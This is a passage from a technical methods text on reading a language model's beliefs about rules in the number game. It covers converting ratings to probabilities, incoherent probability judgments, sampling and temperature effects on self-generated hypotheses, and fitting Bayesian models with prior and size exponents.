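Suppose the model understands the items as intended and rates the five rules 90, 60, 50, 40 and 30, with no requirement that the ratings add up to a fixed total. The usual way to convert the ratings to probabilities is to divide each by their sum, 270. The table compares the resulting probabilities with the correct posterior and with those from a second conversion, which raises each rating to the fourth power before dividing by the new sum.

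| Hypothesis | Rating | Divided by total | Fourth power, divided by total | Bayesian posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of 2, from 2 to 64 | 90 | 0.333 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| Multiples of 8 | 60 | 0.222 | 0.147 | 0.093 |
| Multiples of 4 | 50 | 0.185 | 0.071 | 0.043 |
| Even numbers | 40 | 0.148 | 0.029 | 0.016 |
| The interval 5–20 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.009 | 0.105 |
| *Implied probability that the program accepts 12* | | 0.444 | 0.109 | 0.163 |

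Simple division implies a probability of 0.444 for the number 12, nearly three times the correct value. For 32 it implies 0.889, close to the correct 0.895, because four of the five rules contain 32 and it matters little how the weight is divided among those four. An experimenter who checked the ratings only on numbers like 32 would wrongly conclude that they were very accurate.

Division treats a hypothesis rated 90 as three times as probable as one rated 30, but nothing in the model's reply supports that ratio. The model may use 90 for "very likely" and 30 for "unlikely", in which case the ratio of the underlying probabilities could be much larger. The fourth power was chosen here to fit the leading rule, which it does to three decimals. The same five ratings can therefore describe a learner who is quite undecided or one who is fairly sure, depending on the exponent the experimenter picks.

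The order of the ratings is stronger evidence than their size. The model ranked the interval last, but the correct posterior ranks it second. No conversion that preserves the order can correct this error, and taking the fourth power makes it worse, giving the number 7 a probability of 0.009 instead of 0.105.

The experimenter can choose the exponent in advance using problems with known answers, such as the task in *General Decision Models*. The prompt states how many tickets with each of four labels are in a bag, and how probable a certain clue is for each label. Someone draws a ticket at random, and the model gives a probability for every label given the clue. Suppose the bag holds five tickets labelled A, three B, one C and one D, and the clue has probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying each count by its clue probability and dividing by the total of the products gives 0.32,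 0.39, 0.26 and 0.03. If a model's normalised ratings on many such bags are consistently too even, an exponent above 1 will correct them. The correction may not carry over fully to the number game, where the model has to work out the likelihoods itself.

The choice of scale limits which probabilities the ratings can express. On a scale from 1 to 7, if a model gives one rule the top score and the other four the bottom score, the top rule's probability is only 7/11, or 0.636. On a list of 30 rules, the maximum is 0.19. Subtracting 1 from every rating or using a scale that starts at 0 removes this ceiling. A scale from 0 to 9 is still too coarse to express large ratios. The correct probability of "powers of 2" is about 46 times that of "even numbers", but the largest ratio between nonzero ratings is 9 to 1, so the model must either overstate the probability of "even numbers" or rate it 0. A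 scale from 0 to 100 is fine enough for this example.

### Which digit counts as the rating

Single-digit ratings have a compensating advantage when the provider exposes token probabilities. The whole rating is usually one token, so the experimenter can see how likely the model was to give each rating, and then has to choose how to summarise those probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 100, an opening "9" could be the full rating or the start of 90.

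Suppose that for "multiples of 4" the model gives a probability of 0.45 to the digit 0, 0.30 to 5 and 0.25 to 8. Using the most likely digit, 0, would drop the rule from the distribution, although the model would write 5 or 8 on more than half of all runs. A single sampled digit could be any of the three. The probability-weighted mean is 0.30 × 5 + 0.25 × 8 = 3.5 and requires only one call to the model. The average of many sampled digits approaches the same value, but still has a standard error of about 0.3 after 100 calls.

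The weighted mean is the best of the three for estimating a distribution, but it gives too much weight to rules the model almost entirely rejects. If the model writes 0 for a rule nine times in ten, and otherwise any digit from 1 to 9 with equal probability, the rule's weighted mean is 0.5, and many such small amounts add up on a long list.

Martorell and Bianchi use the weighted mean over the ten digits. They study a model's ratings of its own states, such as wellbeing and interest, rather than of hypotheses, but they carefully test whether the digits measure what they are meant to measure. In eight open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, they compared the ratings with probes, which are directions in a model's internal activations that track each state. Shifting the activations along a probe changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state,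 so the digits were not arbitrary.

The ratings were also not very specific. A rating was more closely associated with its own probe than with the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. Ratings of different states tended to rise and fall together, with a mean correlation of 0.23, while the probes, read before the question, were slightly negatively correlated on average. If ratings of hypotheses behave similarly, part of each number reflects a general tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of the rule, and reading the digit more precisely can't remove that part.

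Where a rating and its probe were clearly associated, the probe accounted for 13.6% of the variation in the rating when Martorell and Bianchi read it just after the question, but only 2.0% when they read it over the model's preceding response. Asking the question had changed the model's state, and presenting a list of hypotheses might likewise affect its later answers. The models in this study are small by current standards and answered without reasoning first, so the figures are a reason to check a larger model's ratings but don't show how inaccurate those ratings would be.

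An experimenter can also score a list without asking for ratings. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) gives a model the background and research question of a scientific paper and measures how improbable the text of each of 16 candidate hypotheses is under the model, one at a time. The least improbable candidate counts as the model's top choice. This method ranked scientific hypotheses better than asking a model to judge them. In the number game, the wording would be a serious problem, since "even numbers" is a far more common phrase than "the whole numbers from 5 to 20" whatever the examples are. An experimenter could partly correct for this by measuring how much the examples change the probability of each hypothesis's text and comparing those changes.

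### Why separate ratings can add up to more than 1

Earlier models also gave probabilities that did not add up correctly. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 about weather and political events in 2025. They combined the answers into sums that equal zero if the probabilities are coherent. One such sum is the probability that a day is rainy, plus the probability that it is cold but not rainy, minus the probability that it is rainy or cold. Sums like this one, with more terms added than subtracted, tended to come out above zero, as they do with people's answers. The larger models' sums were closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent.

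Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. According to the theory, a person imagines N instances of a situation, counts how often the event occurs, and combines the count with a prior of strength β that pulls the answer toward 0.5. An underlying probability θ then appears, on average, as

reported probability = (Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

Every answer therefore includes the same constant, c = β/(N + 2β), however improbable the event. For two outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the pull toward 0.5 cancels and the answers still total 1. For a complete list of K mutually exclusive rules, the formula gives

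total = 1 + (K − 2)c

With N = 10 and β = 1, c is 0.083 and the ratings of the five rules sum to 1.25. "Powers of 2" is rated 0.703 instead of 0.744, a small error, but "even numbers" is rated 0.097 instead of 0.016. Dividing each rating by 1.25 makes them sum to 1 but leaves the distribution too flat, with a probability of 0.309 for the number 12. Subtracting c from each rating and then dividing by the new total recovers the correct values. The experimenter can estimate c from the original total, here as 0.25/3, if the list is complete and the model treated the rules as exclusive.

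Asking about each rule and its negation doesn't help with this error. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) obtains a confidence from 0 to 10 for a claim and for its opposite, in separate calls, and divides each by the sum of the two. This corrects for a model that inflates both numbers by the same factor. But under the Bayesian Sampler the two already sum to 1, so "even numbers" would stay at 0.097. The paper also compares stated confidence with three other methods. A paired multiple-choice question scored by token probabilities did best overall on its two benchmarks, which is some reason to prefer multiple-choice questions to stated confidence where both are available.

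Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994) offers another explanation for people's inflated totals. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A)/(s(A) + s(B)). Breaking a description into explicit parts reminds people of possibilities they had neglected, so the parts together usually get more support than the whole did. Under this theory, as under the Bayesian Sampler, two complementary answers can total 1 while the answers for a longer list total more than 1.

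Both theories imply that an experimenter can make a kind of rule look more probable by splitting it into several items. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.105 to intervals in general and divides it equally among three of them. With c at 0.083, a short list with the single item "some interval of consecutive numbers" would get a rating of 0.171 for that item. A long list with three separate intervals would get 0.113 for each, or 0.338 together. When the ratings are divided by their total, the intervals' share is 0.137 with the short list and 0.238 with the long one, although the model's underlying probabilities are the same. This is a problem for the number game, where any list has to group or omit most of the hundreds of intervals that fit the examples. Running both a short and a long version of the list will show how much the grouping matters for a given model.

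Evidence on newer models is thin and somewhat mixed. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had models decide whether to convict over three rounds, under prosecution and defense conditions. The large models' answers correlated moderately with the Bayesian posteriors, but models of all sizes departed from Bayes' rule, even when the prompt told them to follow it. Gemma-4 with reasoning on did follow Bayes' rule in Filbry and colleagues' protein task, but that task states the prior, which makes it closer to a calculation. Neither result shows directly whether a current model's ratings of a list of rules form a coherent probability distribution.

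An instruction to use Bayes' rule also changes what the ratings measure. The persuasion study found that large models could update in several non-Bayesian ways when the prompt described them. A model that can imitate different kinds of learner on request may produce good Bayesian ratings even if its other answers aren't consistent with them.

### Planted errors and missing rules

Planting a wrong item in the list lets us measure the constant in the ratings without assuming that the list is complete. "Multiples of 5" contains neither 8 nor 16, so its correct posterior is 0. If the model gives it 20 points, the other ratings probably also include about 20 points unrelated to the evidence. Subtracting 20 from each of the original five ratings leaves 70, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the implied probability for the number 12 falls from 0.444 to 0.353. That is still more than double the correct value,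 so a constant would explain only part of the error.

It also helps to plant a near miss, such as "multiples of 16", which contains one example but not the other. A high rating for it suggests that the model has not checked the rule against both numbers. The analyst should remove all planted items before dividing by the total. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* uses 15 wrong hypotheses for each correct one, which is harmless for a ranking. But in the running example, 15 wrong items rated 20 each would add 300 to the total and lower the probability of "powers of 2" from 0.333 to 0.158.

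Omitting a good rule does more damage than including bad ones. As Filbry and colleagues point out, a hypothesis outside the set has a prior of 0, and Bayes' rule can never raise it. If the experimenter leaves out "powers of 2", even a perfectly consistent model has to spread its probability over the remaining four rules. The interval then becomes the most probable rule, at 0.41, and the probability for the number 12 rises from 0.163 to 0.64, with nothing in the ratings to show that a rule is missing.

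The list includes the statement "The program follows some other rule" to capture the probability of any hypothesis it omits. An experimenter can test whether this works by deleting "powers of 2" from the list. The probability of "some other rule" should then rise by the 0.744 that "powers of 2" had, and the other ratings should stay the same. If the other ratings rise instead, the model is spreading its confidence over whichever hypotheses are listed, and its ratings on the full list are less trustworthy too.

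If the model puts a large weight on "some other rule", the experimenter learns that the list is inadequate but not what is missing. "Some other rule" doesn't specify which numbers it includes, so it yields no predictions about new numbers. In the deletion test, the probability for 12 could be anywhere from 0.163, if the unnamed rule excludes 12, to 0.907, if the rule includes 12.

In the game of 20 Questions, Filbry and colleagues handle missing hypotheses by adding to the list during play. The model starts with up to 50 animals that might be the answer. It then proposes more based on the questions and answers so far, and a filter removes candidates that have become invalid. This departs from strict Bayesian updating, because a new animal's probability rises from zero to a positive value. In the number game, one could similarly ask the model which other rules it would consider and add them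 to the list.

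## Letting the model write its own hypotheses

To read self-generated hypotheses, the experimenter asks the model for a rule perhaps a hundred times, each time in a fresh context. The share of replies that state a given rule is the estimate of that rule's weight. As with yes/no questions, the prompt can't suggest a rule, and the model may also write rules the experimenter never thought of. However, the experimenter has to work out which numbers each written rule covers. The estimate also depends on how well the model samples from its own uncertainty, and models often do this poorly.

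### The prompt and the coding

The prompt can open like the earlier ones, with the program and the two randomly drawn numbers, and then continue: "Write one rule that the program might be following. State it in one sentence that makes clear exactly which numbers it accepts." If the prompt asked for "the rule" instead, the model could reasonably give its best guess every time, which would cause the same problem as always giving the more likely answer to a yes/no question. The word "might" encourages the model to give alternatives, but it doesn't specify how often to give each one, so it only partly solves the problem.

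The prompt should not include a sample rule, because even "for example, multiples of 5" could bias the replies toward multiples. In *Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (2026), models had to work out how to open five boxes, with instructions that misleadingly pointed to matching colors. Their first hypothesis was consistently about matching colors.

The next step is to translate each reply into its extension, the set of numbers the rule covers. The most reliable way is to write a short function that accepts or rejects a number and run it on every number from 1 to 100, which gives the exact set. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) represent each hypothesis as an English description and a Python program. For measurement, it is probably better to generate the program in a separate call, since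 a model prompted for both a rule and its code may be more likely to propose rules that are easy to code.

"Powers of 2 from 2 to 64" and "divisors of 64 greater than 1" cover the same six numbers, so a comparison of sets will merge them, but a language model acting as judge might not. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) uses such a judge and prompts it to return 1 if the proposed rule "exactly matches the meaning" of the true one and 0 otherwise. The two descriptions above arguably differ in meaning, so the judge could reasonably return 0. An experimenter who needs a judge, because the cases are too many or too vague to check with code, should ask it whether two rules cover the same cases. The experimenter should first test the judge on pairs with known answers, including pairs that almost match, such as powers of 2 with and without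 1.

Some replies are hard to translate precisely. Two translators may disagree about whether "powers of 2" includes 1, so the experimenter needs to choose a convention before counting. "Numbers close to 8 and 16" doesn't specify exactly which numbers it includes, so any program for it will have arbitrary boundaries. It seems best to count such vague replies separately.

Other replies will state a clear rule that wrongly excludes one of the examples. In *BED-LLM*, a method for choosing good questions in games like 20 Questions, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o regularly proposed candidates that contradicted earlier answers, and did so more often as the game went on. Their method discards those candidates, which makes sense for playing the game. When the aim is to describe the model, the share of invalid rules is itself a result, and the experimenter should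 report it before dividing each valid rule's count by the total number of valid replies.

Suppose all 100 replies to the examples 8 and 16 are valid. Of these, 61 read "powers of 2", 19 "2 raised to a whole-number power", 8 "numbers you get by doubling from 2", 7 "multiples of 8", 3 "even numbers" and 2 "divisible by 2". Counting each wording separately would give the leading rule a share of 0.61. Merging wordings that describe the same rule leaves three hypotheses: powers of 2 with a share of 0.88, multiples of 8 with 0.07 and even numbers with 0.05.

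### How many draws are enough

If the model writes a hypothesis with probability p, the chance that it never appears in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. A hypothesis with a probability of 0.10 is missing from 20 draws 12% of the time and from 50 draws 0.5% of the time. "Even numbers", with a probability of 0.016, would be missing from 100 draws 20% of the time, and the experimenter would need 186 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

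Small samples can also make a model look more certain than it is. A model that wrote "powers of 2" with the correct probability of 0.744 would give ten identical replies about 5% of the time. Ten identical replies are therefore weak evidence that a model has only one hypothesis, and many comparisons use at most ten runs. *CogGym* used ten runs per model, and on one trial all of them gave the same justification, though chance is a less likely explanation there because several models agreed.

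Chance is unlikely to explain the missing hypotheses in the sample of 100. If the model drew from the correct posterior, fewer than 2 in every 100,000 such samples would omit the interval 5–20. The share for "powers of 2" would have a standard error of 0.044, and the observed 0.88 is about three standard errors above the correct 0.744. This imaginary model's distribution is therefore too narrow, and more sampling would confirm that.

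When no correct posterior is available, the experimenter can use the counts alone to estimate how much probability the sample has missed. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, approximates the total probability of all unseen hypotheses by dividing the number of hypotheses seen exactly once by the number of draws. If 100 draws include 12 rules that appear only once, about 12% of the model's future replies will be new, and the experimenter should keep sampling. The sample above has no such rules, so the estimate is zero. The estimate does not cover hypotheses that the model never writes but would rate highly if shown them.

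### What temperature does to the counts

Temperature 1 is the natural setting here, as it is for repeated yes/no questions. If temperature acted on whole hypotheses, and the model's weights equalled the correct posterior, a temperature of 0.5 would square every weight and rescale the results to add up to 1. "Powers of 2" would rise from 0.744 to 0.962, the interval would fall from 0.105 to 0.019, and "multiples of 8" would fall from 0.093 to 0.015, so an experimenter who left the temperature at 0.5 would conclude that the model was nearly certain.

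However, a model chooses one token at a time rather than a whole hypothesis, and temperature acts on each choice separately. Suppose every reply begins with "Powers", "Multiples", "Even" or "Numbers", with "Numbers" leading only to "Numbers from 5 to 20". "Multiples" starts with a probability of 0.136, the total for "multiples of 8" and "multiples of 4". The squaring applies first to this total and then to the choice between 8 and 4. "Multiples of 8" ends up at 0.026 and "Numbers from 5 to 20" at 0.019, so the two swap ranks. "Powers of 2" gets 0.949 instead of 0.962.

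The number of ways to phrase a rule also matters. A description of an interval can naturally open with "numbers from", "integers between", "anything in the range" and so on. If the interval's 0.105 is split equally over five openings, each has 0.021. A temperature of 0.5 squares each share separately, so the interval's total falls to about 0.004, a fifth of what it had with a single opening. At temperature 1, the five shares still add up to 0.105 once the experimenter has merged them. Low temperatures therefore favor rules with one standard name, even if the experimenter merges the phrasings afterwards.

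Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution over every next token, even where only one continuation makes sense, so some of the added variety is mistakes such as "multiples of 9". Higher temperatures also don't reliably produce the missing alternatives. Choudhury and colleagues found that the distribution of the models' own answers was usually heavily overconfident, concentrated on a few possibilities, even with careful prompting and a high temperature.

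### Whether the draws reflect uncertainty at all

Counting replies assumes that the model samples fairly from its own hypotheses, but models don't sample fairly even in much simpler tasks. When people ask for a number, language models favor certain ones. According to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, both creates and strengthens these biases. The number game is close to that task because so many of its rules contain a number that the model has to pick. A bias toward 7 could raise the count for "multiples of 7" without any support from the examples.

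*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports a similar weakness. A model sees a series of flips of a biased coin, and its next-token probabilities show what bias it has inferred. The models often began with poorly calibrated priors, but as flips accumulated they updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires. Priors matter most when a model has seen little data, as when an experimenter shows it only two numbers.

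The bag of ten tickets used to calibrate ratings, five of which are labelled A, can also show how much a given model over-concentrates its answers. This time, the model has to draw one ticket at random and name it. Over 100 fresh contexts, a fair sampler would name A about 50 times, give or take 5. If the model names A 95 times, its hypothesis counts are probably too concentrated as well. A result near 50 is weaker evidence that the hypothesis counts are sound, because the ticket prompt includes an explicit instruction to draw at random and the hypothesis prompt does not.

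Piriyakulkij and colleagues used models without extended reasoning to propose hypotheses, partly because, they argue, developers train reasoning models to output the single answer that earns the most reward, while this task calls for many plausible ones. They give this as a reason for their design choice, not as a measured result. Their argument fits the problem with asking for "the rule", because a model that reasons its way to the best answer will find the same one each time, and the variation between its lines of reasoning may not match the probabilities of the rules.

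### Asking for a list in one call

An experimenter can also ask for several hypotheses at once, with a prompt such as "Write five different rules that the program might be following." The model generates each rule with the earlier ones in its context, so it avoids repeating itself, and one call may produce rules that would take hundreds of independent draws to appear.

When the model lists several rules at once, their frequencies don't measure their probabilities, because each rule appears at most once per list, however much probability the model gives it. Repeating the request and counting how many lists include each rule doesn't recover the probabilities either. Suppose a model wrote lists of two by drawing from the correct posterior without repeats. "Powers of 2" would appear on 95% of the lists and the interval on 43%, although their probabilities are 0.744 and 0.105. With lists of five,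 all five rules would appear every time. The first item on each list is closest to an independent draw, but asking for five rules may change which one the model writes first.

Later items also depend on earlier ones in ways other than avoiding repeats. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested models on generating random items and on sampling from a normal distribution. A model's plan for the rest of its output shifted as its own text accumulated, and then settled. A list that opens with "multiples of 8" might continue with "multiples of 4" and "multiples of 2" and never reach an interval. Generating several short lists in separate contexts is a sensible precaution.

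Choudhury and colleagues weighed these trade-offs and chose the joint method. They request candidates in batches with a prompt that encourages diversity, have the model check each candidate against the answers so far, remove inconsistent candidates and duplicates, and weight the rest equally. They then pick the question they expect to reduce uncertainty most. Across a range of models and subjects, this raised the success rate at 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model for questions. Filbry and colleagues build on this protocol in their animal-guessing procedure and also request candidates jointly, at a temperature of 1.3.

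Equal weights work well for that purpose because choosing a good question mainly requires a varied set of plausible hypotheses. But they don't show how likely the model thinks each listed hypothesis is. In the running example, a list of all five rules would give each rule a probability of 0.2 and the number 12 a probability of 0.6, when the correct value for 12 is 0.163. An experimenter who wants weights that reflect the model's beliefs has to get them another way.

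### Treating hypotheses as proposals

The weights can come from Bayes' rule. In the hybrid method, the model only proposes hypotheses, and the experimenter computes each one's weight from its prior and likelihood. The model has to write a hypothesis at least once for it to be included, but repeats don't change its weight.

For the sample of 100 replies, this is the calculation from the worked example, limited to the three rules the model proposed. The third column below gives the results.

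| Hypothesis | Share of draws | Reweighted | Correct posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of 2, from 2 to 64 | 0.88 | 0.872 | 0.744 |
| Multiples of 8 | 0.07 | 0.109 | 0.093 |
| Even numbers | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| The interval 5–20 | 0 | 0 | 0.105 |
| Multiples of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.043 |
| *Implied probability that the program accepts 12* | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.163 |

Reweighting puts the three proposed rules in the right proportions to one another, but the interval and the multiples of 4 stay at zero because the model never proposed them. The estimate for the number 12 falls from 0.05 to 0.019, further from the correct 0.163. Most of that 0.163 comes from the two missing rules, and reweighting lowers the weight of "even numbers", the only proposed rule that contains 12.

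When hypotheses are weighted by prior times likelihood, counting each distinct hypothesis once avoids using the same evidence twice. The model was given 8 and 16 before it wrote anything, so its counts already reflect the examples. Multiplying those counts by prior times likelihood would use the examples again and give "powers of 2" a probability of 0.989.

The method is recent and has mostly been used to model how people learn. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), Kevin Ellis had a language model propose concepts in English, then reweighted them by a likelihood and by a prior estimated from human data. He tried this on the number game, among other tests. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), Piriyakulkij and colleagues extended the method to a game in which the learner also designs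 experiments, so the set of hypotheses has to change as results arrive.

Their 2026 work on language and code uses a prior that favors short English descriptions and a likelihood computed by running the Python program. The method keeps a limited set of hypotheses, called particles. After each new example, the language model receives the current set and proposes revisions. The method then reweights the results by likelihood and resamples them, dropping improbable particles and copying probable ones. On 250 tasks in which the learner infers a procedure from lists of numbers, the method used five proposals per example, and its predictions of which tasks people find hard were better than those of an earlier symbolic system that searched up to 500,000 programs.

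In the number game, the limited set of particles makes the order of the examples matter. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on numbers around 30, and they keep that idea when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of 3 and ignore the 31. The model reproduces both effects. Exact Bayesian inference over all the hypotheses would give the same posterior in either order, because a product of likelihoods doesn't depend on the order of its terms. When the experimenters gave people a memory task at the same time, the anchoring grew stronger, and cutting the particles from 70 to 20 had the same effect in the model. Anyone who collects proposals after each example, rather than after all of them, can expect some dependence on order. If the set of examples is fixed, their order is easy to shuffle from call to call.

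Reasonable evidence suggests that dividing the work this way improves accuracy. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of choosing among candidate models of some data, using the same numerical method to fit the parameters in both. The language model's own choice matched the true model family in 79.3% of cases, and choosing by Bayesian evidence matched it in 84.8%. On 100 of the list tasks, *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search* reports a mean accuracy of 0.487 for a procedure that writes out hypotheses and tests them, 0.359 for GPT-4o answering directly, and 0.521 for people.

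Reweighting can improve the answers without giving a better reading of the model. If the experimenter instead assumes weak sampling, the likelihoods cancel, and the same 100 replies give "even numbers" 0.50, "powers of 2" 0.33 and "multiples of 8" 0.17. The leading rule changes with no new replies from the model. The reweighted numbers depend on both the model's proposals and the experimenter's assumptions, and only the proposals are evidence about the model. The raw shares, despite their faults, are therefore the measurement of the model's own distribution, and the reweighted column is a standard to compare them with.

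### How much of the space the model covers

All of these variants depend on the model writing the relevant hypotheses. *HypoSpace* (2025) tests this with puzzles for which a program can list every valid hypothesis, meaning every one that fits the evidence, such as all the causal graphs that agree with a set of interventions. It scores the share of proposals that are valid, the share that are not repeats, and the share of all valid hypotheses that the model finds. As the number of valid hypotheses grew, the model's proposals often remained valid, but it repeated itself more and found a smaller share of the total, which checking validity alone would have missed. This happened in reasoning models as well as ordinary ones.

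Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, a set of tests for hypothesis generation, planted known hypotheses in synthetic data. As the tasks became harder, even the best combinations of model and method recovered only 38.8% of the planted hypotheses. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, 240 generated hypotheses contained 93 distinct propositions, out of 1,740 that the format allowed. Picking 240 at random would have given about 224 distinct propositions. A model that has good reason to prefer some propositions ought to repeat them, but the other 1,647 were never proposed, and the hybrid method gives each of those a probability of zero.

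The examples may also influence the proposals less than one would hope. *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning* (2024) compared hypotheses that models wrote with and without labelled examples, using accuracy at classifying new cases, ratings from language models, and pairwise choices by nine people. Removing the examples lowered the hypotheses' quality very little. The tasks were about real-world subjects that a model already knows a good deal about, so the result may not carry over to an arbitrary program that accepts numbers. It is still a reason to see what the model writes when the prompt leaves out 8 and 16.

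That control gives a rough prior, which lets us test whether the model updates consistently. If the model writes "even numbers" three times as often as "powers of 2" when it has no examples, it should write "powers of 2" about 23 times as often as "even numbers" after seeing the two examples, which are 69 times as probable under "powers of 2". The sample of 100 has 88 answers of "powers of 2" and 5 of "even numbers", a ratio of about 18 to 1, which is close enough given how uncertain a count of 5 is. The ratios may not always agree because, as Choudhury and colleagues point out, a language model generally implies one joint distribution when it produces the hypothesis before the data and a different one when it produces the data first.

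Sampling more hypotheses helps only with rules that the model occasionally writes, so it can't close the evaluation–generation gap. The rules that sampling misses are probably the more complex ones, since the May 2026 comparison of the three readouts found that models write simpler hypotheses than the ones they endorse. Most of the 680 intervals that contain 8 and 16 are likely to be missed too, because they have no familiar name.

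## Fitting a Bayesian model to the answers

Suppose a language model that has seen 8 and 16 accepts 12 in 39% of repeats. The expected rate is 16% for a learner who assumes strong sampling and 70% for one who assumes weak sampling. The language model may underweight the size of the rules, or it may weigh size correctly but assign intervals a higher prior probability than the analyst does. Fitting a Bayesian model with adjustable parameters to many answers at once can often distinguish these two explanations.

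### Two exponents

A simple version puts one exponent on the prior and another on the size of the rule:

P(h | X) ∝ P(h)^a × |h|^(−bn)

This formula applies to every hypothesis h that contains all n examples, and the others get 0. The ∝ sign means the analyst still has to divide by the total. Setting a = b = 1 gives the strong-sampling posterior from the worked example, and changing b to 0 gives the weak-sampling one. A learner with a = 0 ignores the prior, and one with a > 1 exaggerates it. A learner with b between 0 and 1 favours narrow rules, but less than random sampling from the concept would justify.

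Ellis's model of human answers in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* has a learnable temperature on the posterior, which is equivalent to forcing a and b to be equal. Changing the temperature can make the modeled learner more or less decisive overall, but it can't describe a learner who trusts the prior and neglects size.

To fit the parameters, the analyst picks values for a and b, computes the probability of yes for every number in the experiment, and uses these to calculate the probability of the model's replies. A computer repeats this over a grid of values and keeps the pair that makes the replies most probable. The fit also needs a small lapse rate, the share of replies that have nothing to do with the rule. None of the five rules contains 3, so without a lapse rate a single accidental yes to 3 would have probability zero for every a and b. Lake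 and colleagues fit a lapse rate for every model they compare.

### Which numbers reveal which parameter

With a = 1, the probability of yes for 12 is 0.70 at b = 0, 0.39 at b = 0.5 and 0.16 at b = 1. It falls steadily as b rises, so a measured yes rate corresponds to one value of b. If 39 of 100 answers are yes, the estimate of b is 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.08, which is good for one question. The number 32 would be a poor choice, because its probability of yes only rises from 0.80 to 0.82 to 0.90 over the same three values.

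This assumes that the analyst knows a. When b is 1, a hardly matters in the running example because the five priors are so similar. Raising a from 0 to 2 only raises the answer for 12 from 0.145 to 0.178. At lower values of b, a matters more. A learner with a at 0 and b at 0.38 also gives 12 a probability of 0.39. Asking about 7 doesn't distinguish the two learners, because both give it 0.18. Asking about 24 does, because the learner with a at 0, which ignores the prior, gives it 0.43 and the other gives it 0.33.

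To measure the parameter a properly, the analyst needs a rule that fits the examples well but is very implausible beforehand, such as "powers of 2 except 32". Suppose the analyst adds this rule to the list with a prior of 0.002, a hundredth of the prior for "powers of 2". With b at 1, the probability of yes for 32 is then 0.89 at a = 1, 0.81 at a = 0.5 and 0.46 at a = 0, where the prior is ignored and only the fit to the examples counts.

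Varying the number of examples is better still, because it depends less on having the right prior. For "powers of 2" against "even numbers", the natural logarithm of the posterior odds is

−0.41a + 2.12bn

Each further example that fits both rules adds 2.12b to the log odds, whatever the learner's priors. An experimenter can recover the two weights after one, two, three and four powers of 2, plot the log odds against n, and divide the slope by 2.12 to get b. An error in the assumed priors moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

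### Errors that look like a change in b

Several measurement errors can shift b even when the model's treatment of size hasn't changed. If a model follows the strong-sampling posterior exactly, the true b is 1. Sampling its answers at a temperature of 0.5 lowers its probability of yes for the number 12 from 0.163 to 0.037, which raises the fitted b to 1.75. The error is hard to detect from the number 2, because the observed rate of 0.91 is close to the 0.92 that this b predicts. A bias toward yes, with 10% false yeses and 2% misses, instead lowers the estimate to about 0.78. The analyst therefore has to correct for these effects before fitting the model or include parameters for them.

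A wrong prior is harder to detect. Suppose the same model's prior gives the interval 5–20 three times as much weight, relative to the other rules, as the analyst's prior does. The model's probability for 12 is then 0.31, and an analyst using the original prior would report a b of 0.65, which wrongly suggests that the model only partly follows the size principle. The answer for 7 reveals the error, because the fit predicts 0.16 but the model's actual probability is 0.26. Analysts should therefore publish the largest disagreements between the fit and the answers along with the parameters.

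The prior can come from Tenenbaum's model, from what the language model writes when it sees no examples, or from the probability of each rule's wording under a language model. Ellis tried the last of these on human data with a small open model and got a decent fit after 50 to 100 proposed hypotheses. For measuring a language model, the no-examples prior is probably the closest to what the fit needs, but it has all the sampling problems of self-generated hypotheses.

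A recovery test shows whether a fitting procedure works at all. The analyst simulates answers from a learner with known parameters and checks that the fit returns them. Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, ran a more demanding version on Auto-Psych, their system of AI agents that write and test models of human behaviour. They generated answers from a published model, hid that model from the agents, and checked whether the agents could write something close to it. In the number game and two other tasks, the agents' models came closer to the hidden one than any of the remaining published models did. A two-parameter fit is much simpler, and a recovery test on it takes minutes.

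### The default setting and thinking mode

The May 2026 study *Hypothesis generation and updating in large language models* fits a Bayesian model of this kind to language models' answers in the number game. By default, the language models tended toward strong sampling and favoured narrow rules. In thinking mode, where a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answers moved toward the prior.

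This direction is surprising, because written reasoning usually brings models closer to Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated the rule without reasoning, while modern reasoning models computed the exact posterior and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. But the prompt in their protein task includes all the information needed for the calculation. In the number game, the model also has to decide whether the size of a rule matters, which depends on how the examples were chosen.

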